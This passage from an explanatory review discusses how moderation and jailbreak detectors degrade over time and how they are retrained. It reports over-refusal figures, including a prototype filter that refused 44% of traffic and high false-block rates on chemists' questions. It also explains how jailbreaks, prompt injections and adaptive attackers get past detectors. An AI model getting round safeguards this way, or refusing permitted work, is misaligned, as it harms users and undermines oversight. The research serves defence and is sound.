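Bayes' rule shows how to combine such evidence. For each new fact,

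new odds of evasion = old odds × P(fact | evasive) / P(fact | not evasive).

The numbers in this example are invented. A moderator finds an unfamiliar word and knows that about one in five such words has turned out to be evasive, so the odds that this one is evasive are 1 to 4. The word first appeared just after the platform blocked an older word with the same meaning. If 50% of evasive words and 10% of other unfamiliar words show this timing, it multiplies the odds by 5. The odds become 5 to 4, which is a 0.56 probability that the word is evasive.

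The moderator then learns that people use the word just as often on a site with no filter. If this is true of 10% of evasive words and 50% of others, the finding multiplies the odds of evasion by 0.2, which returns them to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. A moderator who checked only the timing would have concluded that the word was probably evasive.

Multiplying the two factors assumes that the facts are independent once we know whether the word is evasive. Among evasive words, those that appeared just after enforcement must be as likely as the rest to be equally common elsewhere. This may be false, because "unalive" had years to spread beyond the platforms where people used it to avoid filters, while a week-old code has had almost no time. Equal use elsewhere could then count more heavily against evasion for a new word than the factor of 0.2 allows. Other pairs of facts overlap so much that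 multiplying their factors counts the same evidence twice. For example, a word that appeared after enforcement cannot have had users before it, so the lack of earlier users adds no evidence.

Even a good estimate of evasion may be of little help in predicting harm. Suppose that 10% of evasive uses of a word are harmful and 5% of other uses are. If we treat the probability of evasion as the share of uses that are evasive, raising it from 0.20 to 0.56 raises the probability of harm only from 6.0% to 7.8%. If a platform blocked the word at the higher estimate, more than nine in ten of the uses it blocked would be harmless.

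An experiment would test the cause more directly. The platform could stop filtering the plain word for a random group of users, tell them so, and see whether they return to it. This would be reasonable for "sex" or "lesbian", but not for a term that people use to sell drugs to children.

### DriftGuard's five monitors

A platform can also check whether the change has made its classifier worse at catching harm, without identifying the cause. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, built a system that does this for toxic comments. It compares a new batch with a reference batch in five ways and updates the classifier if any of these comparisons shows a large enough change.

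Let p be the classifier's estimated probability that a comment is toxic, and let Δ mean the value in the new batch minus the value in the reference batch. The five monitors are:

- **Global text drift:** JS(P_ref, P_new), the Jensen–Shannon distance between the batches' frequencies of short character sequences. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and never exceeds 1.
- **Identity harm:** Δ(share of comments labelled as identity attacks) and Δ(average identity-attack score).
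- **Uncertainty:** Δ(average H), where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). H is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 when p is 0.99.
- **Toxic risk:** Δ(average p) and Δ(share of comments flagged).
- **Missed harm:** Δ(number of toxic comments passed / number of all comments).

Two of the monitors produce two values each, so there are seven values in all. The trigger fires when any one of them exceeds its threshold. This makes DriftGuard less likely to miss a change, but it also produces more false alarms. If each value independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. Both DriftGuard experiments contained a real shift, so they do not show how often the trigger fires without one.

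The first experiment used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The researchers trained a classifier on earlier comments and tested it on 6,500 from 2017. In the second experiment, they trained on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and tested on deliberately tricky texts from DynaHate.

| Value | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text drift | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
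| Share of identity attacks | 0.005 | +0.0325 (alarm) | No labels |
| Average identity-attack score | 0.01 | +0.0313 (alarm) | No labels |
| Uncertainty | 0.03 | +0.0065 | +0.2188 (alarm) |
| Average toxic probability | 0.03 | −0.0007 | +0.1409 (alarm) |
| Share flagged | Not given | −0.0011 | +0.1653 (alarm) |
| Missed harm | 0.005 | +0.0123 (alarm) | +0.1311 (alarm) |

On Civil Comments, the monitors for identity attacks and missed harm raised alarms, but the global monitor did not. Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring the text as a whole is not enough. That seems right, but the result depends heavily on the alarm threshold. The global monitor also raised no alarm when the researchers switched to an entirely different dataset, so its threshold of 0.30 was probably too high to be useful.

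The missed-harm monitor requires someone to label the new comments. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live platform could use delayed reviews or disagreements between models instead, but they did not test this. The identity monitor also relied on human labels, so it was inactive on DynaHate.

None of the monitors tracks false positives by community. Suppose a group writes 2% of all comments, and its new slang raises the false positive rate on its harmless comments from 3% to 10%. If nearly all its comments are harmless, the share of comments flagged across the platform rises by about 0.14 percentage points, far too little for most monitors to detect. The missed-harm value does not change. DriftGuard would probably raise no alarm while the group's false positives more than tripled.

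### What the update achieved

After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent comments. The target mix is 280 toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss, 200 toxic comments about identity that it is likely to miss, 200 harmless comments that it is likely to flag, and 120 comments that it is most uncertain about. Xin and colleagues call this a "hard-mix" update. It changes only a small set of added parameters and the final layer, so it takes little enough compute to repeat often. They compared it with an update on 800 random recent comments, half of them toxic.

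| Test | Update | Recall | Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 0.845 | 0.0773 | 0.815 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 0.850 | 0.0499 | 0.824 |
| Civil Comments | Hard-mix | 0.878 | 0.0611 | 0.833 |
| DynaHate | None | 0.711 | 0.1594 | 0.557 |
| DynaHate | Random | 0.817 | 0.0787 | 0.586 |
| DynaHate | Hard-mix | 0.852 | 0.0813 | 0.601 |

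The hard-mix update has the highest recall in both tests, but the figures for the random update contradict each other. For any classifier,

missed share = share of comments that are toxic × (1 − recall).

The other rows imply that about 50% of the Civil Comments test set and 55% of the DynaHate test set were toxic. At those proportions, the random update's missed shares correspond to recalls of about 0.90 and 0.86, but the printed recalls are 0.850 and 0.817. If the missed shares are right, random updating beat the proposed method in both tests.

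The paper's accuracy and F1 figures help identify the misprints. On Civil Comments, they fit a recall of about 0.85, so the missed share is probably wrong and the hard-mix update did find more of the toxic comments. On DynaHate, they fit a recall of about 0.857 for the random update, very slightly above the hard-mix update's 0.852. Only one of the two tests therefore supports choosing the 800 comments carefully.

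The comparison with no update has a different problem, which is how the thresholds were chosen. Xin and colleagues chose the original model's threshold on the old data, but chose each updated model's threshold on labelled comments from the new data, aiming for a recall of at least 0.85. The updated models' recall on DynaHate is close to 0.85 partly because the researchers chose thresholds to reach it. Lowering the original model's threshold might have achieved a similar recall without retraining.

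A lower threshold also flags more harmless texts. The paper does not report false positive rates, but they follow from the accuracy, the recall and the share of toxic comments. On DynaHate, the original model flagged about 63% of harmless texts and the hard-mix model about 71%. These texts are unusually difficult, so the rates would be lower on ordinary comments. Still, an automatic update that aims for a fixed recall can make the filter stricter for everyone, including people whose new slang set off the drift detector.

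### Changes in the filter itself

DriftGuard's operator decides when the classifier changes, but companies that rent a model from a provider often do not. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured how providers' moderation changes when the text stays the same. They saved copies of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat them about every two weeks. They also sent the pages to OpenAI's separate moderation service.

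Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%. OpenAI announced neither change. The moderation service's results stayed constant between public updates, so it is a safer choice for studying language change than a chat model's refusals.

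The percentages are less dramatic than they look, because the rise for abortion came from just two pages. Chance also plays a part, since a model can respond differently to the same request. When Dai and colleagues repeated the request for "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. Some refusals may have been unrelated to the topic, since about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. But chance does not explain everything, because the model refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers.

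Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective had similar effects. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that the changes in its scores altered how language models ranked against one another.

A company can also break its own filter by accident. Some safety classifiers take as input an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. If the company updates the language model, these numbers change, and a classifier trained on the old ones may stop working correctly. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates by adding noise to the embeddings of news comments. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of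 its errors with high confidence, so a monitor that looked for low confidence could easily have missed the failure.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as changing the embedding's direction by about one degree, but their formula implies a much larger change. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They did not test a real update, so it is unknown how often this kind of collapse happens in practice.

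A company can check for changes in the filter by keeping a fixed set of labelled messages and scoring them again at regular intervals. Suppose the filter flags 50 of 1,000 stored messages in March and 80 of them in April, while the share of new messages it flags rises from 5% to 8%. The stored messages have not changed, so the filter has, and this could explain the whole increase. If the filter instead flags the same 50 in April, the cause is more likely to be in the new messages. The check can miss an update that changes how the filter scores recent slang, because the stored messages may not contain that slang.

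Users may also react to a change the provider never announced. If a stricter filter starts to block a harmless word, some people will soon replace it, and a detector that compares texts will date the drift to the replacement. Without the results from the stored messages, an engineer could easily conclude that the users changed before the filter did.

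## Weekly retraining of a jailbreak detector

Once a platform knows its classifier is out of date, it usually has to retrain it on newly labeled examples. Paying people to label every message would cost too much. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) let the classifier label the new examples itself. They tested this on jailbreaks, whose writers are plainly trying to get around a restriction, though that restriction is usually the AI model's own training rather than a separate filter.

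### Ten months of attacks

The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak combines a reusable text, called the exploit, with a harmful request that the attacker can swap for another. They left out exploits that work for only one request and attacks spread over several messages.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a set of real conversations with a public chatbot. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the researchers ran every prompt through the language model Mistral, read the 1,200 that drew a toxic reply, and found 54 jailbreaks. A jailbreak that failed on Mistral would have stayed in the harmless set.

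About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites and have real dates. The other 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. Votes do not measure how often people used each exploit, so the researchers simulated each one's popularity from 188 archived copies of the site. They assumed that half the attackers are novices, who choose an exploit with a probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half are experienced and choose an exploit in proportion to how fast its net votes are rising.

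Suppose three exploits have 60, 30 and 10 net votes and are gaining 0, 2 and 8 votes a day. Novices choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and experienced attackers 0%, 20% and 80% of the time. Averaging the two gives 30%, 25% and 45%, so the newest exploit is already the most common. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day this way and paired each with a different harmful request.

Those 3,000 jailbreaks come from only 76 exploits, so each exploit appears about 40 times on average. Much of the test therefore measures whether the detector recognises text it has seen before. This is fairly realistic, since many people copy jailbreaks instead of writing them. The simulation may also make the attacks change too slowly, because old, popular exploits keep their votes and half of the simulated attackers keep choosing them. That would make self-training look more effective than it is, because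 it depends on slow change.

The attacks are also three years old. Newer evidence with dates is available for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page to redirect an AI agent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,552 distinct injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Injections that tried to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the total in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. New combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal appeared in every quarter, but the final quarter of the study added only 19 to the 595 already known.

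This looks like gradual change too. But Chen and colleagues collected only pages that an existing classifier flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns, so they could have missed a new kind of injection.

### How the detector retrains itself

Piet and colleagues built their detector from a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and trained it on the first month of prompts with human labels. At the end of each later week, the current detector labels every prompt from that week as a jailbreak or harmless. The researchers add the prompts and these labels to the training set without anyone checking the labels, then train a new detector on the full set and use it for the following week.

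A classifier can learn from its own labels. For example, a new jailbreak might combine a familiar opening with an unfamiliar ending. The detector recognises the opening, so it labels the whole text a jailbreak. After retraining on this text and its label, the detector associates the ending with jailbreaks too, and it can recognise next month's version even if the attacker has replaced the opening.

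| Retraining | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the lower false positive rate, the detector that was not retrained missed 42 of every 1,000 jailbreaks, while each of the two retrained detectors missed 3. In a separate calculation, the miss rate of a detector that was never retrained rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining on human labels had no measurable benefit over retraining on the detector's own labels.

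A 0.1% false positive rate amounts to about 20 wrong flags in the whole collection, so the exact figures at that rate depend on very few harmless prompts. The mix of prompts matters more, because about one in six was a jailbreak, which is probably far more than most chatbots receive. With 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, only about 0.5% of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks here would be harmless. If jailbreaks were as rare as the harmful messages in the earlier base-rate example (one in 1,000), about half of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. The detector would then be retraining on jailbreak examples that were about half wrong. Piet and colleagues did not test whether it would still improve.

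### When self-training fails

The researchers also changed the conditions to find out where the method breaks down. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Human labels at the start | Later retraining | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
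| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month | Weekly, only the final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With one week of labels, self-training did slightly worse than not retraining the detector. The half-point difference could be chance, because Piet and colleagues ran this experiment once, and the unretrained detector's recall in the main experiment had a margin of error of two points. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the self-trained detector was ahead, by 97.3% to 95.5%. But it could not reach a 0.1% rate, and the same weak starting detector reached 99.8% with human labels. In the last two rows, a cheaper model gained little or nothing from its own labels, although it learned very well from human ones.

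Errors in the first detector matter so much because each round can multiply them. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved for simple linear classifiers that if every change in the data is small enough, the error after T rounds is at most about

e^(cT) × (α₀ + a term that shrinks like 1/√n),

where α₀ is the first classifier's loss (a measure of its error), n is the number of new examples in each round and c is a constant. They also constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two rounds. In that case, a starting loss of 1% can grow to 16% after ten rounds, while a starting loss of 0.1% grows to 1.6%. Real data should be kinder than this, but a large first set of good labels is still the best protection.

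The size of each step also matters. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell male from female high-school students in portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy to 77%, while self-training on portraits from the intervening decades in chronological order raised it to 84%.

Self-training did not help when they instead mixed a growing number of the final images into the earlier ones. A new jailbreak often spreads this way, as a finished text that more and more people copy. The method still worked for Piet and colleagues, probably because most new exploits in 2023 reused the phrasing of older ones.

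A sudden change can make self-training harmful. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained a hate-speech classifier on one collection of posts, then retrained it on its own labels for another collection with different selection criteria and a different definition of hate. Over six transfers, its average AUC (where 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.672 to 0.647. Using labels from a larger language model, Llama 3, raised the AUC to 0.861, which shows that the classifier could still learn about the new posts from better labels.

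Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by keeping only the prompts the detector was least certain about. Recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8% when they kept the most uncertain half, and to 96.8% when they kept the most uncertain tenth. The detector's labels are most likely to be wrong on these prompts. DriftGuard's update also favoured difficult comments, but people had labelled those.

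A lack of easy examples may also be part of the problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor retrains its commercial guardrail on examples that other language models write and label. When the training data kept only the examples that the current guardrail got wrong or was unsure about, the retrained guardrail's F1 score was 8 to 9 points lower than when some easy examples were included.

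### Judging a prompt by its effect

A self-trained detector can learn only from attacks that it already partly recognises. Piet and colleagues tested theirs on two kinds of attack that don't appear in their collection. These came from GCG and AutoDAN, programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, the detector caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks.

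They therefore developed a second method, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model and ignores how it reads. OpenAI's moderation service first checks the chatbot's reply, and only prompts that drew a harmful reply go further. GPT-4o-mini then separates the suspected exploit from the request. Finally, the system attaches the exploit to ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to Mistral. If the ten replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

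Counting kinds of harm avoids the common mistake of treating a long violent story as a universal jailbreak, which unlocks many kinds of harm. Mistral may continue such a story whatever request the system attaches. All ten replies would then be harmful, but they would contain only one kind of harm.

| Share detected | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from 2023 that drew a harmful reply | Not given separately | 95.9% |
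| All jailbreaks from 2023 | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| GCG attacks that drew a harmful reply | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN attacks that drew a harmful reply | 10% | 51% |

Both methods had a false positive rate of about 1% on the 2023 prompts. Active monitoring did worse on familiar attacks, partly because it looks only for jailbreaks that succeed. It did far better on unfamiliar attacks, and most of its misses there happened because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the exploit from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense.

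This approach could help a platform avoid confusing slang with evasion. A harmless question in an unfamiliar dialect should not make a model answer ten unrelated harmful requests, so it should pass the test however strange its wording looks. Nobody has tested this on dialects, and the moderation service in the first step can make mistakes. One of the requests wrongly flagged in the study was to summarise a survey about how parents learn of child abuse.

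The method also cannot detect most of the coded language described in earlier sections, because a term like a drug seller's "snow" disguises one request and does not unlock others. The check also runs after the model has answered, so a platform has to delay the reply or accept that some attacks will succeed before anyone notices. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method mainly to alert analysts to new attacks, so that they can add examples to the detector's training set.

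*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to look for new kinds of attack. The system measures how unusual a model's internal representation of each attack prompt would be for each known source of attacks. One version averages this evidence over ten prompts and raises an alarm only if every known source fits badly three times in a row, so a switch from one known source to another should not set it off.

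This version detected 45.8% of the unseen sources, and another that retains information from the whole stream detected 64.8%. Adding either to an existing guard raised the share of successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points. The system needs a run of attacks from the same source, which may be hard to isolate on a service where thousands of people are writing at once.

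### When a word changes its meaning

Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label of a given text never changes. In the notation used earlier, p(x) and p(y) can change but p(y|x) stays fixed. This is reasonable for universal jailbreaks, because a text that tells a chatbot to drop its rules was a jailbreak in February 2023 and was still one in December.

For slang the assumption is often false, and self-training then cannot recover. Suppose two platforms start with the same classifier and receive exactly the same messages, but a new word of praise stays friendly on one and becomes an insult on the other. Self-training uses only the messages and the classifier's own labels, so it produces the same classifier on both platforms, and that classifier must be wrong about the word on at least one of them. In practice the surrounding words would probably change too, which would help the classifier,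 but a short message may not contain any other words.

The error can also become harder to correct. If the classifier learned the word as harmless, it labels each new insult harmless and adds it to the training set. The evidence for the old meaning grows every week, even if nobody uses the old meaning any more.

The same process could entrench early mistakes about a dialect, though this is an inference, since Piet and colleagues did not measure results by dialect. Suppose a toxicity classifier's first training set contains ten harmless messages with a phrase from African American English, and annotators wrongly labelled six of them as harmful, as they often did with such tweets. A classifier that judged these messages by the phrase alone would score them at 0.6. If 20 more arrived each week, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would label them all as harmful and retrain on those labels.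 After ten weeks, 206 of its 210 examples would have the wrong label, and the score would be about 0.98. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would have let these messages through at the start, but not after ten weeks.

If annotators had mislabelled only four of the ten, self-training would have pushed the score towards zero and removed the error. Self-training amplifies the first classifier's tendencies, so it helps groups that the classifier already handles well and can harm those that it handles badly. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, found this pattern in image and text classification. When models learned partly from their own labels, groups with high initial accuracy tended to gain the most, while those with low initial accuracy gained little or even lost accuracy. Average accuracy still almost always rose.

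### Attackers who respond to the detector

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. That was probably true of most people who copied a popular jailbreak in 2023. A determined attacker would adapt, and Chen and colleagues show how much difference that makes.

They tested prompt injections against an agent running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without a detector that screened each page. Without the detector, the original injections succeeded on 4.0% of tasks. A program then revised each failed injection based on how the agent had responded, for up to 64 attempts in total, which raised the success rate to 93.6%. With the detector, which blocked 94.5% of the pages containing original injections, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 60.4% after eight attempts and 84.2% after 64.

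The detector thus slowed the attacker without stopping the attacks. A real attacker would usually learn less from each failure than this program did, so the figures are probably too pessimistic. But an automated attacker can make 64 attempts in much less than a week, so weekly retraining would come too late. It is better suited to attacks that spread from person to person.

Self-training worked on the 2023 data, but the study did not include attackers trying to corrupt the detector's labels, so the result also does not show whether self-training can withstand poisoning.

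### Choosing a retraining schedule

These results favour spending most of the labelling budget at the start. A month of human labels followed by self-training did better than a week of labels, however often the detector retrained afterwards. The exact length of the labelling period matters less than whether the first set covers the wording the detector will have to classify, including the dialects of the service's users.

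The best interval depends on how fast the attacks change. When the detector started out well, retraining it monthly worked as well as retraining it weekly, with 99.7% recall in the final month of data. When it started out poorly, retraining less often made its performance worse. Some events should prompt retraining off schedule. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining whenever a company updates the language model that supplies a classifier's embeddings, and the discovery of a new attack is an equally good reason.

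Sangfor retrains in response to new threats. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report that each round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language.

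Each round still starts with human review. When at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise, which a drift detector cannot do. Human review also makes the system harder to poison.

Relying on an automatic trigger for retraining is risky. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that retrains when prompts look unlike its training data. After learning each of ten attack types, it blocked all the test attacks of that type. But when Ming and colleagues tried the guard on two kinds of misinformation, the trigger never fired because the texts looked like ordinary writing.

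Sangfor's training examples also help the detector distinguish a prompt's style from its harmfulness. For a new style of jailbreak, the system writes both harmful and harmless prompts in that style. The company's original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. A platform could do the same with a dialect, although synthetic examples would be a poor substitute for messages from its speakers.

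Human checks need not be very expensive. In the six transfers that Shubeli and colleagues studied, combining 200 to 800 human labels with labels from a model was enough to beat the best method that used no human labels. Combining the two sources mattered more than how the researchers chose which posts to label. Some of the checks should cover randomly chosen messages, because a reviewer who sees only uncertain cases will miss the classifier's confident mistakes. The choice of reviewers also matters. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

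A platform needs a set of harmless messages that it never uses for training. According to *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may produce a very different false positive rate on real conversations, so the set should come from real users. It also needs many messages from each dialect, because a detector that flags none of 3,000 harmless messages could still have a true false positive rate as high as 0.1%. People should recheck the labels from time to time in case a word's meaning has changed.

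Each new detector should pass this test before it replaces the old one. Sangfor already refuses to release a version whose F1 score on any earlier threat has fallen by more than five points. It trains every version from the same base model, so it can discard a bad one and go back to the previous one. A platform could add a similar limit on wrong flags for each community, which would block an update that catches more jailbreaks by flagging more of one group's ordinary messages.

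## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has built safety classifiers to detect information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a much narrower purpose than catching insults or coded language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which combined an input filter with an output filter. Anthropic has used such filters on its more capable models since May 2025.

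A missed message could do far more damage here than on a social platform, so Anthropic can reasonably accept many more wrong flags for each attack it stops. Those flags tend to affect chemists, biologists and students, whose technical vocabulary can trigger a classifier just as slang can.

### From a written policy to training examples

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the published list for chemical weapons, forbidden topics include obtaining restricted chemicals and turning them into weapons. Permitted topics include school chemistry, cleaning products and baking. Unrelated crimes such as counterfeiting money are also permitted, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons.

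A language model without safety training writes questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers then use software to translate the examples, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping their meaning. They train the classifiers on the results and on ordinary harmless text, which helps limit false positives.

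Unlike in policy-as-prompt, the rules only shape the training data. The classifier therefore takes less compute to run, but changing a rule means generating new examples and retraining.

This method avoids one source of bias because the labels come from the topics on the list, not from crowdworkers judging whether a phrase in African American English is offensive. But the generating model writes all the examples, so if it rarely writes in a dialect, the training data will include few harmless examples of that dialect. It is also important to reword the harmless examples as well as the harmful ones, because otherwise the classifier could learn to treat odd wording itself as a sign of danger.

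Examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though they contain no attacks. The researchers set the threshold to keep false positives below a limit, and a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry more accurately can use a lower threshold, which catches more attacks, without exceeding that limit. In early experiments, they also reduced false positives by adding wrongly blocked topics to the list and retraining the classifier. A company could do the same for a dialect or a new slang word once it knew about the problem.

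The first version's instructions required the input filter to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or "a new language", whether or not the content was harmful, and any conversation that it could not understand at all. There is a good reason for this rule, since a private code could defeat an output filter completely. But it would also block a pupil who taught Claude a secret alphabet for a school project. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many harmless users it affected.

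### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions. They submitted 113 reports after an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No report described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

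Blocking only some of the answers is useful because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose a process has 50 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time with full help from an AI system. The chance of completing all 50 is then 7.7%. If the filter reduces the success rate of each step to 77%, that chance falls to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues base the 77% on their most successful attacker, but they offer the calculation only as an illustration, and it doesn't account for people repeating a failed step.

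The prototype was too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers therefore built a second version with a longer list of harmless topics, more rewording and new thresholds. This version targeted only chemical weapons and blocked over 95% of attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

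The hired attackers tested the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, not the improved version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the resulting classifier had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

### False positives on specialist vocabulary

The average also concealed large differences between subjects. MMLU and GPQA are sets of exam questions, and GPQA's are at graduate level.

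| Material | Blocked by the chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Chatbot conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, besides the 3.6% that Claude refused itself |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

If errors are independent, a student who asks ten MMLU-style questions has about a 14% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, while a professional chemist who asks ten GPQA-style questions has about a 95% chance.

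Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while catching the same share of attacks. The questions were harmless in every case, so the smaller classifiers had probably misread some of them. However, they compared the classifiers at a detection rate of only 20%, so the result does not show how much a larger classifier would help at the rate a real service needs.

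The training examples may also have contributed. The list of permitted topics is mostly everyday and school chemistry, such as soap, perfume and photosynthesis, while the forbidden list covers synthesis and purification. A classifier could learn from this that advanced chemistry is usually dangerous, just as a toxicity classifier can learn that a word is offensive when its training data contains few friendly uses. Asking the same harmless question in technical and plain language would show how much of the gap comes from vocabulary. Some of it probably comes from subject matter, because a question about making a medicine resembles one about making a poison.

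### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system with two stages. While Claude writes an answer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. The first stage is a probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_probe = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. A higher value means that harm is more likely. The system averages the value over neighbouring words, so a single alarming word is less likely to set it off. The probe costs almost nothing to run because Claude has to compute the activations anyway.

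If the probe's value exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

In a month-long trial alongside real traffic, ending on 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the refusal rate across all exchanges was 0.05%.

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did. These errors can lead to refusals because the probe not only selects exchanges for a closer look but also contributes more than half of the final score. Suppose the probe gives a chemist's harmless question a score of 3 and the second classifier, which is more accurate here, gives it −2. The final score is 0.75, so a system with a threshold of 0 would still refuse. The real threshold is not public. Cunningham and colleagues did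 not repeat the GPQA test for false positives, so it is unclear whether the new system wrongly refuses fewer of chemists' questions.

Anthropic compared four designs on a new set of eight weapons questions. It counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
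|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the table contains a fairer comparison. Anthropic's newer implementation of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the design changed. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it, and its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

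The evidence that it is safer is weaker because it rests on so few discovered weaknesses. At the old design's rate, 226,000 attempts would reveal about four weaknesses on average, but two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance alone. Experts working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### What an answer reveals about a question

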